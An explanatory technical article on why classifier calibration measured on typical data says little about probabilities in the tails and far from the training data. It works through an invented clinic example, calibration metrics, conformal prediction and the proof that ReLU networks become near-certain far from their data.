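# Classifier probabilities far from the training data: why calibration in the bulk can fail in the tails

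## Class probabilities, calibration and distance from the training data

A classifier is a statistical model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as ill or healthy for a patient. Many classifiers also give a probability for each class, which users often need more than the class itself. A doctor might order another test if the probability of illness is 0.3 and begin treatment if it is 0.95. Developers fit a classifier to training data, which are inputs whose classes they already know. Its probabilities can be accurate for new inputs that resemble the training data, but for inputs far from all of the training data, it can output probabilities close to 0 or 1 that no observation supports.

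In an invented example, a clinic uses one blood measurement, recorded as a deviation from a reference level, to estimate the probability that a patient has a certain disease. Half of the patients in the training data are ill, and every reading lies between −10 and 10. The clinic fits a rule in which the odds of illness are even at a reading of 0 and double with every increase of 10 units. At 10 the odds are two to one, a probability of 0.67, which is correct because two in three patients with readings close to 10 are ill. At 100 the odds have doubled ten times to 1,024 to one, so the rule outputs 0.999, although the training data contain no readings above 10.

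Similar problems can occur with real medical data. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, trained models to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive-care data. They picked one feature at random, multiplied it by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 across the whole test set, and checked whether the models' uncertainty measures could separate the corrupted records from the originals. For most models, the separation got worse as the factor grew and fell far below random guessing, which means these models tended to assign less uncertainty to the corrupted records than to the originals.

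### The true conditional probability

Calling 0.999 wrong requires something to compare it with. The true conditional probability is the long-run share of a class among all inputs with the same feature values x; Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, call it the long-run frequency. Bayes' formula builds it from two ingredients. The class share is the fraction of all patients who are ill. The class density describes how often ill patients produce a given reading, and healthy patients have a density of their own. Then

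P(ill | x) = share(ill) × density(x | ill) ÷ [share(ill) × density(x | ill) + share(healthy) × density(x | healthy)].

Suppose that at a reading of 10 the density is 0.04 per unit for the ill and 0.02 for the healthy. With shares of one half, the formula gives 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.01) = 0.67. Beyond 10, suppose both densities fall towards zero but the density for the ill stays twice as high, so that at 100 they are two trillionths and one trillionth. The formula still gives 0.67, because it depends only on the ratio of the two densities. So a true probability exists even at readings that practically no patient will ever have, and the clinic's rule is off by a third there.

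With real data nobody knows the densities, and the definition is hard to apply when inputs have many features. The intensive-care models of Ulmer and colleagues used 588 features, so many that there are no other patients with identical values among whom to measure a long-run share. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) describes the usual solution, which is to define the probability over a group of inputs that count as indistinguishable by some chosen property, though the result then depends on the grouping.

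With artificial data drawn from known distributions, researchers can calculate the true class probabilities and compare a classifier's output with them point by point. Grefsrud and colleagues scattered points from two equally common classes around a centre, with distances from the centre following a gamma distribution, which is skewed with a long right tail. In one dataset, the distances average 10 for the narrower class (shape 5, scale 2) and 18 for the wider class (shape 3, scale 6). By Bayes' formula, the true probability of the narrower class is 0.67 at distance 10, 0.22 at 20 and 0.02 at 30.

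### Logits, softmax and confidence

Most classifiers compute a score for each class, called a logit, without estimating the class densities. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The probabilities are positive and add up to one.

The clinic's rule fits this form. At a reading of 100, its logits are 3.466 for ill and −3.466 for healthy. Raising e to those powers gives 32 and 0.031, so the probability of illness is 32 ÷ (32 + 0.031) = 0.999. With two classes, the softmax reduces to the sigmoid function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−difference), which depends only on the difference between the logits, here 6.93. At a reading of 10, the difference is a tenth as large, 0.693, and the probability is 0.67.

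Confidence means the largest class probability that the classifier outputs for an input. It is 0.67 at a reading of 10 and also at −10, where the favoured class is healthy. Under the softmax, confidence approaches 1 as the gap between the logits grows. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, trained a neural network on a toy problem much like the clinic's, with one feature and two classes, and its logits kept growing as the input moved away from the data. They call confidence arbitrarily high if, for some input x, the probability of one class tends to 1 as x is multiplied by ever larger numbers, as happens with the clinic's rule.

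Training allows this because the loss it minimises depends very little on rare inputs. Developers usually use the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the class that actually occurred. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, recall the standard result that the expected log loss reaches its minimum only when the outputs equal the true conditional probabilities. However, the expectation weights each input by how often it occurs, so readings near 100 have almost no weight. Suppose a rival rule matches the clinic's up to a reading of 10 and then holds the odds at two to one. The two rules give identical outputs, and so incur identical losses, on every patient in the training data, but at 100 the clinic's rule gives 0.999 and the rival gives 0.67.

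### What calibration requires

A classifier is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed class frequencies, averaged over inputs that received the same prediction. Guo and colleagues give the example that 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should include 80 correct ones. Formally, P(prediction correct | confidence = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1. Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, because a single outcome either happens or does not. Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that a single prediction of 0.7 is always off by 0.3 or 0.7, while ten such predictions are perfectly calibrated if seven are correct.

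Calibration averages over inputs that receive the same predicted probability, so it can hide errors on individual inputs. Suppose a classifier outputs a 0.7 probability of illness for 2,000 inputs, but the true conditional probability is 0.9 for half of them and 0.5 for the other half. On average, 900 + 500 = 1,400 of them turn out to be ill, which is exactly 70%, so the classifier is perfectly calibrated even though it is wrong by 0.2 at every input.

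*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) studies this hidden error, called grouping loss, and shows how much it contributes to the total error. If we score each prediction by the squared difference between the predicted probability of illness and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, the average in the example is 0.21. Of this, 0.17 is irreducible, because individual outcomes remain uncertain even when the true probabilities are known. The calibration error is zero, so the remaining 0.04 is all grouping loss, which is the variance of the true probabilities around 0.7.

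The hidden error does not always change the decisions people make from the output. According to *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025), the averaged probability leads to the same decisions as the individual ones as long as both fall on the same side of the threshold for action. For example, if a doctor treats everyone above 0.4, seeing 0.7 for both groups doesn't change who gets treated. With a threshold of 0.6, however, the doctor treats 1,000 people who should not have been treated.

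One might hope that a classifier's output is close to the true conditional probability at each input. In *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting*, Gao, Parameswaran and Peng (2017) measure this closeness as the average absolute distance between the output and the true probability. They prove that if inputs almost never repeat and no assumptions are made about how the labels arise, no test on a validation sample can reliably distinguish a distance of zero from a large one. They also simulated documents whose true topic probabilities they could compute. Logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the features through a sigmoid, was almost perfectly calibrated on these documents, but its outputs were far from the true probabilities.

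(Usage varies. Grefsrud and colleagues reserve "perfectly calibrated" for a classifier that matches the long-run frequency at every input, and add that no experiment can confirm it. Most of the literature means the weaker, averaged property.)

### Bulk, tail and far region

An input's distance from the training data matters as much as the kind of error. The bulk is the region with most of the training inputs. The tail is the edge of the distribution, where a few inputs still fall. The far region lies beyond the tail and contains no training inputs, and practically never will.

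In the gamma-distributed data, Grefsrud and colleagues put the start of the tail at a distance of about 30 from the centre, and the densities imply that about 6% of points lie beyond it. Only about one point in 12,000 lies beyond 80, so the farthest point in a training set of 10,000 is probably near that distance. The chance that a point lies beyond 700 is less than one in 10^47. No test set drawn at random from this distribution will contain such a point, so the researchers placed some test inputs there by hand.

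Many papers instead use the broader term "out-of-distribution" inputs. Ulmer and colleagues apply it to any input that comes from a different distribution than the training data. Patients from a group left out of the training set are therefore out-of-distribution, even if each of their records would look unremarkable among the training records.

### Uncertain labels and uncertain models

A predicted probability of 0.5 can mean two different things. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with coins in *Experts Don't Cheat*. A model may give heads 50% because the coin is fair, or because it cannot tell which of two coins with opposite biases is being flipped. If the coin is fair, the uncertainty is about the label, and more knowledge would not reduce it (aleatoric uncertainty). If the coin is biased, the true probability is not 0.5, and the model predicts 0.5 because it lacks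 knowledge (epistemic uncertainty).

Researchers often estimate epistemic uncertainty as model uncertainty, which is the spread of a predicted probability across the models that fit the data. For example, they might train ten networks from different random starting points and take the standard deviation of the ten outputs. The average output is 0.5 both when all ten networks give 0.5 and when five give 0.01 and five give 0.99, but the standard deviation is zero in the first case and 0.49 in the second.

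The spread can miss some of the uncertainty because it covers only the fitted models. Suppose the clinic is unsure how fast the odds grow and accepts any factor between 1.8 and 2.2 per 10 units. At a reading of 10, the candidate rules give probabilities from 0.64 to 0.69. At 100, they give probabilities from 0.997 to 0.9996. The measured model uncertainty therefore shrinks as the reading moves beyond the data, even though there is no evidence there. The rule that levels off at 0.67 fits the data just as well, but it is not among the candidates.

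### Two standards for a far prediction

One standard, the truth standard, is that a classifier should output the true conditional probability at every reading, including 100. By this standard, the clinic's rule should give 0.67 at 100, and its error is 0.33. Applying the standard requires either known densities or a great many labelled cases in a region where cases do not occur.

The other answer is that the output should reflect the lack of evidence. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) regard low confidence far from the data as a minimal requirement for any classifier. Their good example is a type of network whose outputs become nearly uniform there, close to 0.5 each with two classes or 0.1 each with ten. Grefsrud and colleagues likewise look for probabilities near 0.5, along with high model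 uncertainty.

A variant of this ignorance standard uses the class shares instead. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, consider the best prediction a model could make without seeing the input. Under the log loss, this is the share of each class in the training labels. Both variants give 0.5 for the clinic, but they differ in intensive care. About 13% of the patient stays in one of the datasets used by Ulmer and colleagues ended in death, so the predicted risk of death for an unreadable record would be 0.13 using the class shares and 0.5 using the uniform answer.

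The clinic's 0.999 fails by either standard, but a prediction can meet one and fail the other. In the gamma-distributed data described above, the true probability of the wider class at distance 100 falls short of 1 by about two parts in 100 billion. A classifier that outputs 0.999 for that class is very nearly right, though it has no evidence from that region. One that outputs 0.5 is off by about 0.5 but correctly reflects the lack of evidence. The 0.999 is better for someone who must act on the number, and the 0.5 is better for someone who wants strange cases passed to a human expert. People disagree about which of the two standards a classifier can be expected to meet.

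## Why a good calibration score says little about the tails

Developers usually check a classifier's probabilities on a test set, a sample of labelled inputs that they kept out of training. A good calibration score on this set is weak evidence about the tail and no evidence about the far region. The score is an average, and tail inputs are too rare to move it much. Also, even if the score in the bulk were perfect, data from the bulk would be compatible with many different true probabilities outside it.

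### The reliability diagram and the expected calibration error

To draw a reliability diagram, developers group test predictions into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. For each bin, they plot the share of correct predictions against the mean confidence. If the classifier is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. Lane advises against plotting each point at the centre of its bin, because the predictions may cluster at one end. Lane also adds error bars, which generally widen as the number of cases in a bin shrinks.

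The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = sum over all bins b of (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. Suppose 600 of 1,000 test inputs fall into a bin with mean confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.93, and the other 400 into a bin with mean confidence 0.70 and accuracy 0.75. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.032.

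The diagram and the score use only pairs of a prediction and an outcome, not the inputs, so a strange input counts the same as a typical one with the same confidence. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives an example where this matters. A predictor outputs slightly more than 0.5 for half of the inputs and slightly less for the other half, while the outcome is a fair coin flip in both halves. Changing every output to 0.5 would make the predictor calibrated. A much smaller change might also be enough, depending on which inputs received which predictions, but even knowing every prediction and outcome wouldn't tell us whether it is.

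### How far the tail can move an average

Let q be the share of test inputs that lie in the tail. If we knew the true conditional probabilities, we could average the absolute error of the classifier's output over all test inputs:

average error = (1 − q) × average error outside the tail + q × average error in the tail

A probability can't be off by more than 1, so the second term is at most q. With q = 0.5%, the tail adds at most 0.005. If the tail predictions are off by 1/3, as the clinic's rule is at a reading of 100, they add 0.0017.

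The same limit applies to the ECE. Each bin's term is 1/N times the absolute value of a sum over the bin's predictions, where each prediction contributes 1 if correct or 0 if wrong, minus its confidence. A single prediction changes the sum by at most 1, so the qN tail predictions together can change the ECE by at most q.

The actual effect is often smaller, because tail inputs share their bins with ordinary ones. Suppose a test set of 10,000 has 50 inputs in the tail, and the classifier gives all of them 0.999 when the true probability is 0.67. They share the top bin with 2,000 inputs from the bulk. The bin then has about 16 fewer correct predictions than it should, which lowers its accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. Few people would notice that on a reliability diagram. And if the classifier is slightly underconfident on the 2,000 ordinary inputs, its overconfidence in the tail offsets this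 and lowers the ECE.

*Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance* (Barbera, Perini and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for recalibrating image classifiers. The lowest ECE was about 0.004 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and about 0.006 on a set of medical images. At worst, a 0.5% tail could account for a score of this size, but errors of a third in the tail would account for less than half of it.

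Scoring the tail separately helps if it contains enough cases. With 50 tail inputs and a true probability of 0.67, the observed frequency has a standard error of 0.07, so an error of 0.33 stands out. With five tail inputs, the standard error is 0.21, and the same error could easily be due to chance. Grefsrud and colleagues scored the tails of their test sets separately and found that some classifiers did worse there, though this did not necessarily show in the overall scores. Separate scoring works at the start of the tail, which holds about 600 of their 10,000 test points, but further out there are no test points to score.

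### Log loss has no upper limit

Log loss is a partial exception because its penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. At a reading of 100, the clinic's rule gives odds of 1,024 to one for illness, so the penalty for a healthy patient is ln(1,025) = 6.93. If a third of patients with this reading are healthy, the average loss there is 2.31, compared with 0.64 for a classifier that outputs the true probability of 0.67. If 0.5% of all test readings were 100, the excess would add 0.008 to the overall score. At a reading of 1,000, the penalty is 69.3, and the same share of readings would add 0.11.

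However, inputs usually become rarer much faster than the penalty grows. In the gamma-distributed data, only one point in 12,000 lies beyond 80, so the average excess there would have to be 12 to add even 0.001 to the score. If a random test set has no points in a region, that region adds nothing to the score, however large the penalty there would have been. Grefsrud and colleagues therefore include scores of this type among those that depend mostly on ordinary inputs.

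A small increase in log loss is also hard to recognise, because nobody knows what log loss a perfect classifier would have on real data. When Barbera and colleagues trained the same network five times on CIFAR-10, its log loss before recalibration was 0.494, give or take 0.018. That variation is about twice the 0.008 increase in the clinic example.

### Coverage guarantees and reweighting

Conformal prediction replaces the single probability with a set of classes that should contain the right one, say, 95% of the time. In one version, the developer takes a calibration set of labelled inputs, ranks the classes for each input by predicted probability, and adds up the probabilities from the top until the sum includes the true class. The developer then picks a threshold that covers the true class for about 95% of these inputs and uses it to build the sets for new inputs. The 95% guarantee holds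 for new inputs from the same distribution, even if the classifier's probabilities are poor.

But the guarantee is an average over inputs, like the ECE. The sets can miss the true class for every input in a 0.5% tail and still reach 95% coverage overall if they cover 95.5% of the rest. Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, observed a milder form of this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Two conformal methods reached 95% coverage overall but fell below it for images unlike the training data and for images with low confidence. Coverage improved when the researchers fitted separate thresholds to groups of similar typicality and confidence. The average set shrank from 21.3 to 15.6 classes for one method and grew from 4.2 to 9.1 for the other. Each threshold needs labelled cases from its own group, so this approach can't extend to inputs far from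 the training data.

Another possible fix is reweighting. A developer who expects more unusual inputs after deployment can give the unusual test cases more weight:

average error on new inputs = average over test inputs of [new density(x) ÷ old density(x)] × error(x)

This assumes that the true conditional probability at each x stays the same and only the mix of inputs changes. Suppose the tail holds 0.5% of the old inputs but 20% of the new ones. Each tail case then gets a weight of 40 and each other case a weight of 0.80. In a test set of 10,000, the 50 tail cases carry a fifth of the total weight, and the resulting average is about as precise as one from 1,160 equally weighted cases. (The usual formula for this is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares.)

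If the old distribution has no density at x, the weight requires a division by zero. The developer also has no labelled case there to weight. A clinic with no readings above 10 can't reweight its data to learn about readings of 100. Reweighted conformal prediction has the same limitation, since it applies the weights to the calibration cases.

### Scores that take account of typicality

In 2023, two research groups studied how calibration depends on whether an input is typical. In *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*, Xiong, Deng and colleagues measured each input's average distance to its ten nearest neighbours in a held-out sample, and called inputs with a large average distance low-proximity. They computed distances between features from the network's last layer before the output, so an odd image counts as typical if its features are close to those of familiar images.

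Their main test covered 504 publicly available ImageNet classifiers. For each classifier, they divided the images into five equal groups by proximity and compared the sparsest group with the densest. They matched images from the two groups by confidence, so that a classifier whose confidence meant the same thing everywhere would be equally accurate on both. For over 80% of the classifiers, the two accuracies differed significantly (72% after correcting for the number of classifiers tested), and accuracy was typically lower in the sparse group. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a single fitted number, did not noticeably reduce the difference.

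The researchers then proposed the proximity-informed expected calibration error (PIECE), which compares confidence with accuracy separately at each level of proximity. In their example, errors of 0.2 in opposite directions cancel between sparse and dense inputs, so the ECE is 0 but the PIECE is 0.2. They proved that PIECE is never smaller than ECE, and on real data it was sometimes much larger. For a language model that sorted Yahoo Answers questions by topic, temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.5%, but the PIECE was still 2.2%.

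PIECE prevents errors at different levels of proximity from cancelling, but it is still an average over all test inputs, so the sparsest 0.5% can add at most 0.005 to it, as with the ECE. The sparse group in the group comparison was also large, containing a fifth of all images. These results are therefore good evidence that calibration worsens towards the edge of the data, but much weaker evidence about the sparsest fraction of a percent.

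Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured atypicality by density instead. They fitted a normal distribution to each class in the network's last layer of features and called an input atypical if its density was low under every class. As atypicality increased, the ECE rose and accuracy fell, both for image classifiers and for a language model used as a classifier. They also prove that logistic regression is overconfident on average, and more so for atypical inputs, even when the true log-odds are a weighted sum of the features. The proof assumes that the features are normally distributed and that their number is a fixed fraction of a large sample. The fitted weights contain sampling noise, and large feature values multiply that noise. So a classifier of the right form can become less reliable away from the centre just because its training sample is finite.

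Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, looked for badly calibrated regions without choosing proximity or any other grouping in advance. They trained a network to place inputs with similar calibration errors close together, then averaged the errors in each neighbourhood. They applied this method to 12 language models on four benchmarks. In 18 of the 48 combinations, the smoothed ECE was at least 0.06 higher in the worst region than overall. But these worst regions held 41% of the test examples on average, so the study is evidence that errors cancel between large groups and provides little evidence about rare inputs. The method is designed to discourage small neighbourhoods, because the average of a few outcomes is too noisy to trust.

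The same noise affects the worst local error in the test set, which Barbera and colleagues reported. On CIFAR-100, their method had the best ECE of those compared, but its maximum local error was 0.70. An isolated test input has few neighbours, so its local average may rest on little more than one outcome. If the correct probability is 0.3 and the event happens, that single outcome gives an error of 0.7. The maximum therefore reflects both real calibration errors and chance, and chance has the most effect where data are sparse.

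Some recent methods take into account where an input lies relative to the data. *FALCON-Discover* (2026) looks for regions of confident errors, using distance from the training data as a separate signal alongside confidence. *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (2026) includes a method that corrects a face-matching probability according to the local density of the data. The correction is a fitted linear formula, so it still has to extrapolate where calibration data are missing, and the paper notes that the output is not guaranteed to return to the uncorrected probability there.

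### What data in the bulk leave open

The second reason is that the data alone can't determine the calibration error in regions they don't cover. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (2026) derives a bound for two neighbouring inputs. The calibration error at one is at most the error at the other, plus a term for how much the predictions differ, plus the change in the true probability of being correct. A developer can control the prediction term by making the predictions smoother. But the change in the true probability is a fact about the world, and nobody has observed it beyond the data.

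The true probability at a reading of 100 is 0.999 if the clinic's rule is correct and 0.67 if the rival rule is correct, with odds that stay at two to one beyond a reading of 10. The two rules agree wherever the clinic has data, so any training set is equally likely under both. A million more patients from the same range wouldn't show which rule is correct, and neither would a calibration test on them.

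Whatever the classifier outputs at 100, it is wrong by at least 0.16 in one of the two worlds. In a third possible world, very high readings come from a harmless condition and the true probability at 100 is 0.001. With this world included, the worst-case error is at least 0.499, and only an output of 0.5 keeps it that low. This is one argument for the ignorance standard, since 0.5 limits the worst-case error when nothing is known, although it may not be close to the true probability.

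Assuming that the true probability changes smoothly narrows its possible values, but only near the data. Suppose the clinic knows that the true probability never changes by more than 0.02 per unit, a little more than the steepest slope of its own rule. The true probability is 0.67 at a reading of 10, so at 15 it must lie between 0.57 and 0.77. By 27 it could be as high as 1, and by 44 it could be anything from 0 to 1.

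### Two normal classes

Stronger assumptions reach further. A common one is that the readings within each class follow a normal distribution. Let class 1 have mean μ1, standard deviation σ1 and share π1, and class 0 have μ0, σ0 and π0. Putting the two normal densities into Bayes' formula and taking logarithms gives the log-odds of class 1:

log-odds(x) = ln(π1 ÷ π0) + ln(σ0 ÷ σ1) + (x − μ0)² ÷ (2σ0²) − (x − μ1)² ÷ (2σ1²)

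Multiplying out the squares leaves x² with the coefficient 1 ÷ (2σ0²) − 1 ÷ (2σ1²). If the standard deviations are equal, this coefficient is zero and the log-odds are a straight line in x with slope (μ1 − μ0) ÷ σ². Logistic regression then has the right form, and near-certainty far from the data is correct. If the standard deviations differ, the log-odds are quadratic, and the class with the larger standard deviation is more probable far enough out in either direction.

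A small difference in standard deviation is enough to reverse which class is more likely far out in one tail. For example, two equally common classes, class 1 and class 0, might have means of 1 and −1. In one version, both have a standard deviation of 2. In the other, class 1 has a standard deviation of 1.95 and class 0 has one of 2.05.

| x | Probability of class 1, equal standard deviations | Probability of class 1, unequal standard deviations |
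|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 40 | over 0.999 | 0.51 |
| 50 | over 0.999 | 0.002 |

More than 99% of inputs fall between −6 and 6, where the two versions differ by at most about 0.02. At 50, both are nearly certain, but of opposite answers. With 500 training cases per class, the difference between the two measured standard deviations has a standard error of about 0.09, so a true difference of 0.10 would be hard to detect.

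With 20,000 cases per class, the difference would be easy to see, but the conclusion about x = 50 would still depend on the assumption that both classes are normal that far out. If their densities change shape beyond 6, the standard deviations measured in the bulk don't determine the odds at 50. More data from the bulk can make the parameter estimates for an assumed form more precise, but it can't confirm that the form holds outside the bulk.

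### Counting cases with a prior

Grefsrud and colleagues reach a related limit by counting cases. Suppose N cases have been observed at some x and s of them belong to class 1. To estimate the true probability ν, a Bayesian starts with a prior distribution for it. The researchers use the Beta(a, a) distribution, which treats the two classes alike and acts as if a cases of each class had already been seen. The estimate is then

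(s + a) ÷ (N + 2a)

Across many repetitions of the experiment, s averages Nν, so the estimate differs from ν on average by a(1 − 2ν) ÷ (N + 2a). This bias is zero for every ν only if a = 0. The estimate is then s ÷ N, the observed frequency, which calibration tests compare with predictions.

| Observed | a = 0 | a = 1 | a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cases | undefined | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 of 1 in class 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
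| 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.892 |

With a = 0, the estimate after a single observation is 1 with zero variance, which amounts to complete certainty. With no observations, the formula gives 0 ÷ 0. With a = 1, the estimate is one half before any data arrive and two thirds after one observation. A larger a keeps the estimate close to 0.5 for longer but adds more bias. After a thousand observations the choice of a hardly matters, so good results in the bulk show little about what probability a classifier gives where it has no data. The researchers conclude that no method can both give unbiased frequency estimates and return to a fixed value where there are no data.

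Unbiasedness is a stricter requirement than calibration averaged across groups, though. Suppose there are many groups of patients whose true probabilities of illness are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and we observe one case in each. Among the groups whose one case was ill, the next patient is ill two thirds of the time. The estimate with a = 1 is therefore perfectly calibrated across these groups, even though it is biased in almost every one of them. So a default of 0.5 can be calibrated across groups if the prior matches how the true probabilities are spread, but nobody can check that match for groups without any data.

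A developer can therefore reasonably require a classifier to be calibrated in the bulk and to fall back to a chosen default, such as 0.5 or the class shares, as the data thin out. The default will have a large error wherever the true probability far out is close to 0 or 1, as it is for two normal classes. To estimate the true probability there instead, the developer has to assume how the classes are distributed beyond the data, and can't check that assumption with a test set from the bulk. Falling back to a default also requires some measure of how much training data lies near an input. In the Beta formula that measure is N, and the estimate returns to 0.5 because N falls to zero. Logistic regression and ordinary neural networks trained on log loss don't calculate such a measure.

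## Why ReLU networks become certain far from the data

Far from the data, a neural network's output depends only on the formula it learned in training. Hein and colleagues proved that in ReLU networks, whose hidden units output max(0, input), the probability of one class tends to 1 as the input moves away from the origin in almost any direction. The result covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, as well as average and max pooling. The proof doesn't use the training data, so it applies to any weights that meet a mild condition.

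### Linear regions

A unit in the first hidden layer multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Units in later layers do the same with the outputs of the layer before. As long as no unit switches between these two cases, the whole network is a linear formula in the features.

Suppose the clinic has new training data in which half of the patients with readings below 0 are ill. Illness becomes more common up to a reading of 6 and then less common up to 10, the highest reading. The clinic fits a tiny network with two hidden units:

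h1 = max(0, x)

h2 = max(0, x − 6)

logit(ill) = 0.4 × h1 − 0.6 × h2

logit(healthy) = 0.1 × h1 − 0.1 × h2

| Reading x | Units switched on | Logit for ill | Logit for healthy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 6 | h1 | 0.4x | 0.1x | 0.3x |
| above 6 | h1 and h2 | 3.6 − 0.2x | 0.6 | 3.0 − 0.2x |

Each row of the table describes a linear region, a set of inputs that switch on the same units. The probability of illness is 0.86 at a reading of 6 and 0.73 at 10.

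With more features, the regions have flat sides, and some extend to infinity. A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N on/off combinations of those units, so the number of regions is finite, though it can be enormous. Each region is also convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

### Every ray ends in one region

Multiplying all of an input's features by a growing factor α moves the input along the ray from the origin through its original position. Hein and colleagues first show that beyond some value of α, this ray stays in a single linear region.

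A ray cannot leave a region and return to it, because each region is convex and so contains the whole segment between any two of its points. The ray therefore passes through each region at most once. Since the number of regions is finite, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves. In the tiny network, the ray towards high readings enters its last region at 6.

### From straight lines to certainty

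In the last region, the logit of each class k changes at a constant rate as α grows:

logit of class k = α × s_k + a_k

Here s_k is the slope of the class along this ray and a_k is a constant. Let class 1 be the class with the largest slope. Putting the logits into the softmax gives

P(class 1) = 1 ÷ (1 + sum over the other classes k of e^−[α × (s_1 − s_k) + a_1 − a_k])

Since s_1 is larger than every other slope, each term in the sum shrinks towards zero as α grows, and the probability of class 1 tends to 1. The constants affect only how large α must be before the probability gets close to 1.

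In the tiny network, the logit for healthy has a slope of 0 beyond a reading of 6, and the logit for ill has a slope of −0.2. The probability of being healthy is 0.993 at a reading of 40, and at 100 it differs from 1 by less than one part in 20 million. It approaches 1 even though the logit for healthy stays at 0.6, because certainty requires only that the gap between the logits keeps growing. Rashid and colleagues prove the converse, that the probability of a class can tend to 1 only if its lead over every other logit grows without limit.

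In each region, the slopes of the logits form a matrix with one row per class and one column per feature. The theorem requires that no two rows are identical. If two classes have identical rows, the difference between their logits is constant, so the odds between them don't change in that region. This happens in the tiny network at readings below 0, where both rows are zero and the probability is always 0.5.

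Hein and colleagues find it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network has identical rows unless its output is constant. In a related experiment that supports this view, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (*Exactness at Inference*, 2026) trained 15 small networks to reproduce the function x², using GELU units, a smooth variant of the ReLU that is common in language models. In 14 of the networks, some units had positive input weights and others had negative ones, and the output grew without limit in both directions. In the remaining network, all input weights were positive, and the output levelled off on the left, as it does in the clinic's network. These networks predicted a number rather than a class, but a flat side arises in the same way.

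Even if all rows differ, two slopes can be equal along a particular ray. Suppose there are two features, and the difference between the logits in the last region is 0.3 × x1 − 0.2 × x2. On the ray through (2, 3), the two terms cancel, so the difference stays constant. On the ray through (2, 2.9), it grows by 0.02 each time α increases by 1. The exceptional rays run parallel to the boundary between the two classes. A randomly chosen direction has zero probability of being one of them, which is what "almost every direction" means.

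### Temperature scaling only moves the certainty outwards

Suppose the difference between two logits is zero at the origin and grows by 0.1 per unit of distance. Temperature scaling divides both logits by the fitted temperature T.

| Distance | Logit difference | Confidence with T = 1 | Confidence with T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.88 |
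| 500 | 50 | over 0.99999 | 0.99995 |

With a temperature of T = 5, the network reaches each level of confidence at five times the original distance. In general, it reaches confidence c at distance T × ln(c ÷ (1 − c)) ÷ 0.1. For c = 0.999, this is 69 units with T = 1 and 345 units with T = 5. Confidence still approaches 1 as distance grows at any finite temperature. An infinite temperature would make every output 0.5, including those in the bulk.

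A developer who fits the temperature on bulk data would also have no reason to choose 5 if the network is already calibrated there. If 73% is the correct probability at a distance of 10, dividing the logits by 5 would lower the network's confidence to 55% and increase the log loss. The fitted temperature would stay close to 1, so the confidence at a distance of 100 would stay close to 0.99995.

Hein and colleagues point out that a reject option doesn't help either. A classifier with this option declines to answer when its confidence is below some threshold, but its confidence on far inputs easily exceeds the threshold. They conclude that no method that uses only the classifier's output can identify such inputs. That is slightly too strong, because a developer could flag logit differences larger in size than any in the training data. In the clinic's network, the difference lies between 0 and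 1.8 for all training patients, so the −17 at a reading of 100 would be flagged. But this check would miss a reading of 20, where the difference is −1 and the network's confidence is 0.73, the same as at 10.

### Which class the network becomes certain of

At a reading of 10, 73% of the clinic's patients are ill, yet at 100 the network is certain that the patient is healthy. The prediction far from the data depends on which class is becoming more common at the edge of the data, even if the other class is still more common there. Illness becomes less common between 6 and 10, so the logit difference (ill minus healthy) has a negative slope. Only another bend could reverse that slope at higher readings, and a bend beyond 10 would not change the loss on any training patient.

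This slope may depend on only a few patients. Suppose the training data contain 50 patients with readings from 6 to 8, where the true rate of illness is about 83%, and 50 with readings from 8 to 10, where it is about 77%. In roughly one such sample in five, illness would by chance be more common in the group with higher readings. A network that followed this apparent trend would give nearly the same probabilities in the bulk as one that followed the true trend, but at a reading of 100 it would give a probability of illness close to 1.

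Rocha and colleagues describe the same process for a ReLU network trained on x² between −3 and 3. The curve has a slope of about 6 at the right edge, so the network continues along the line 6x − 9. At x = 6, the network outputs 27, but the correct value is 36.

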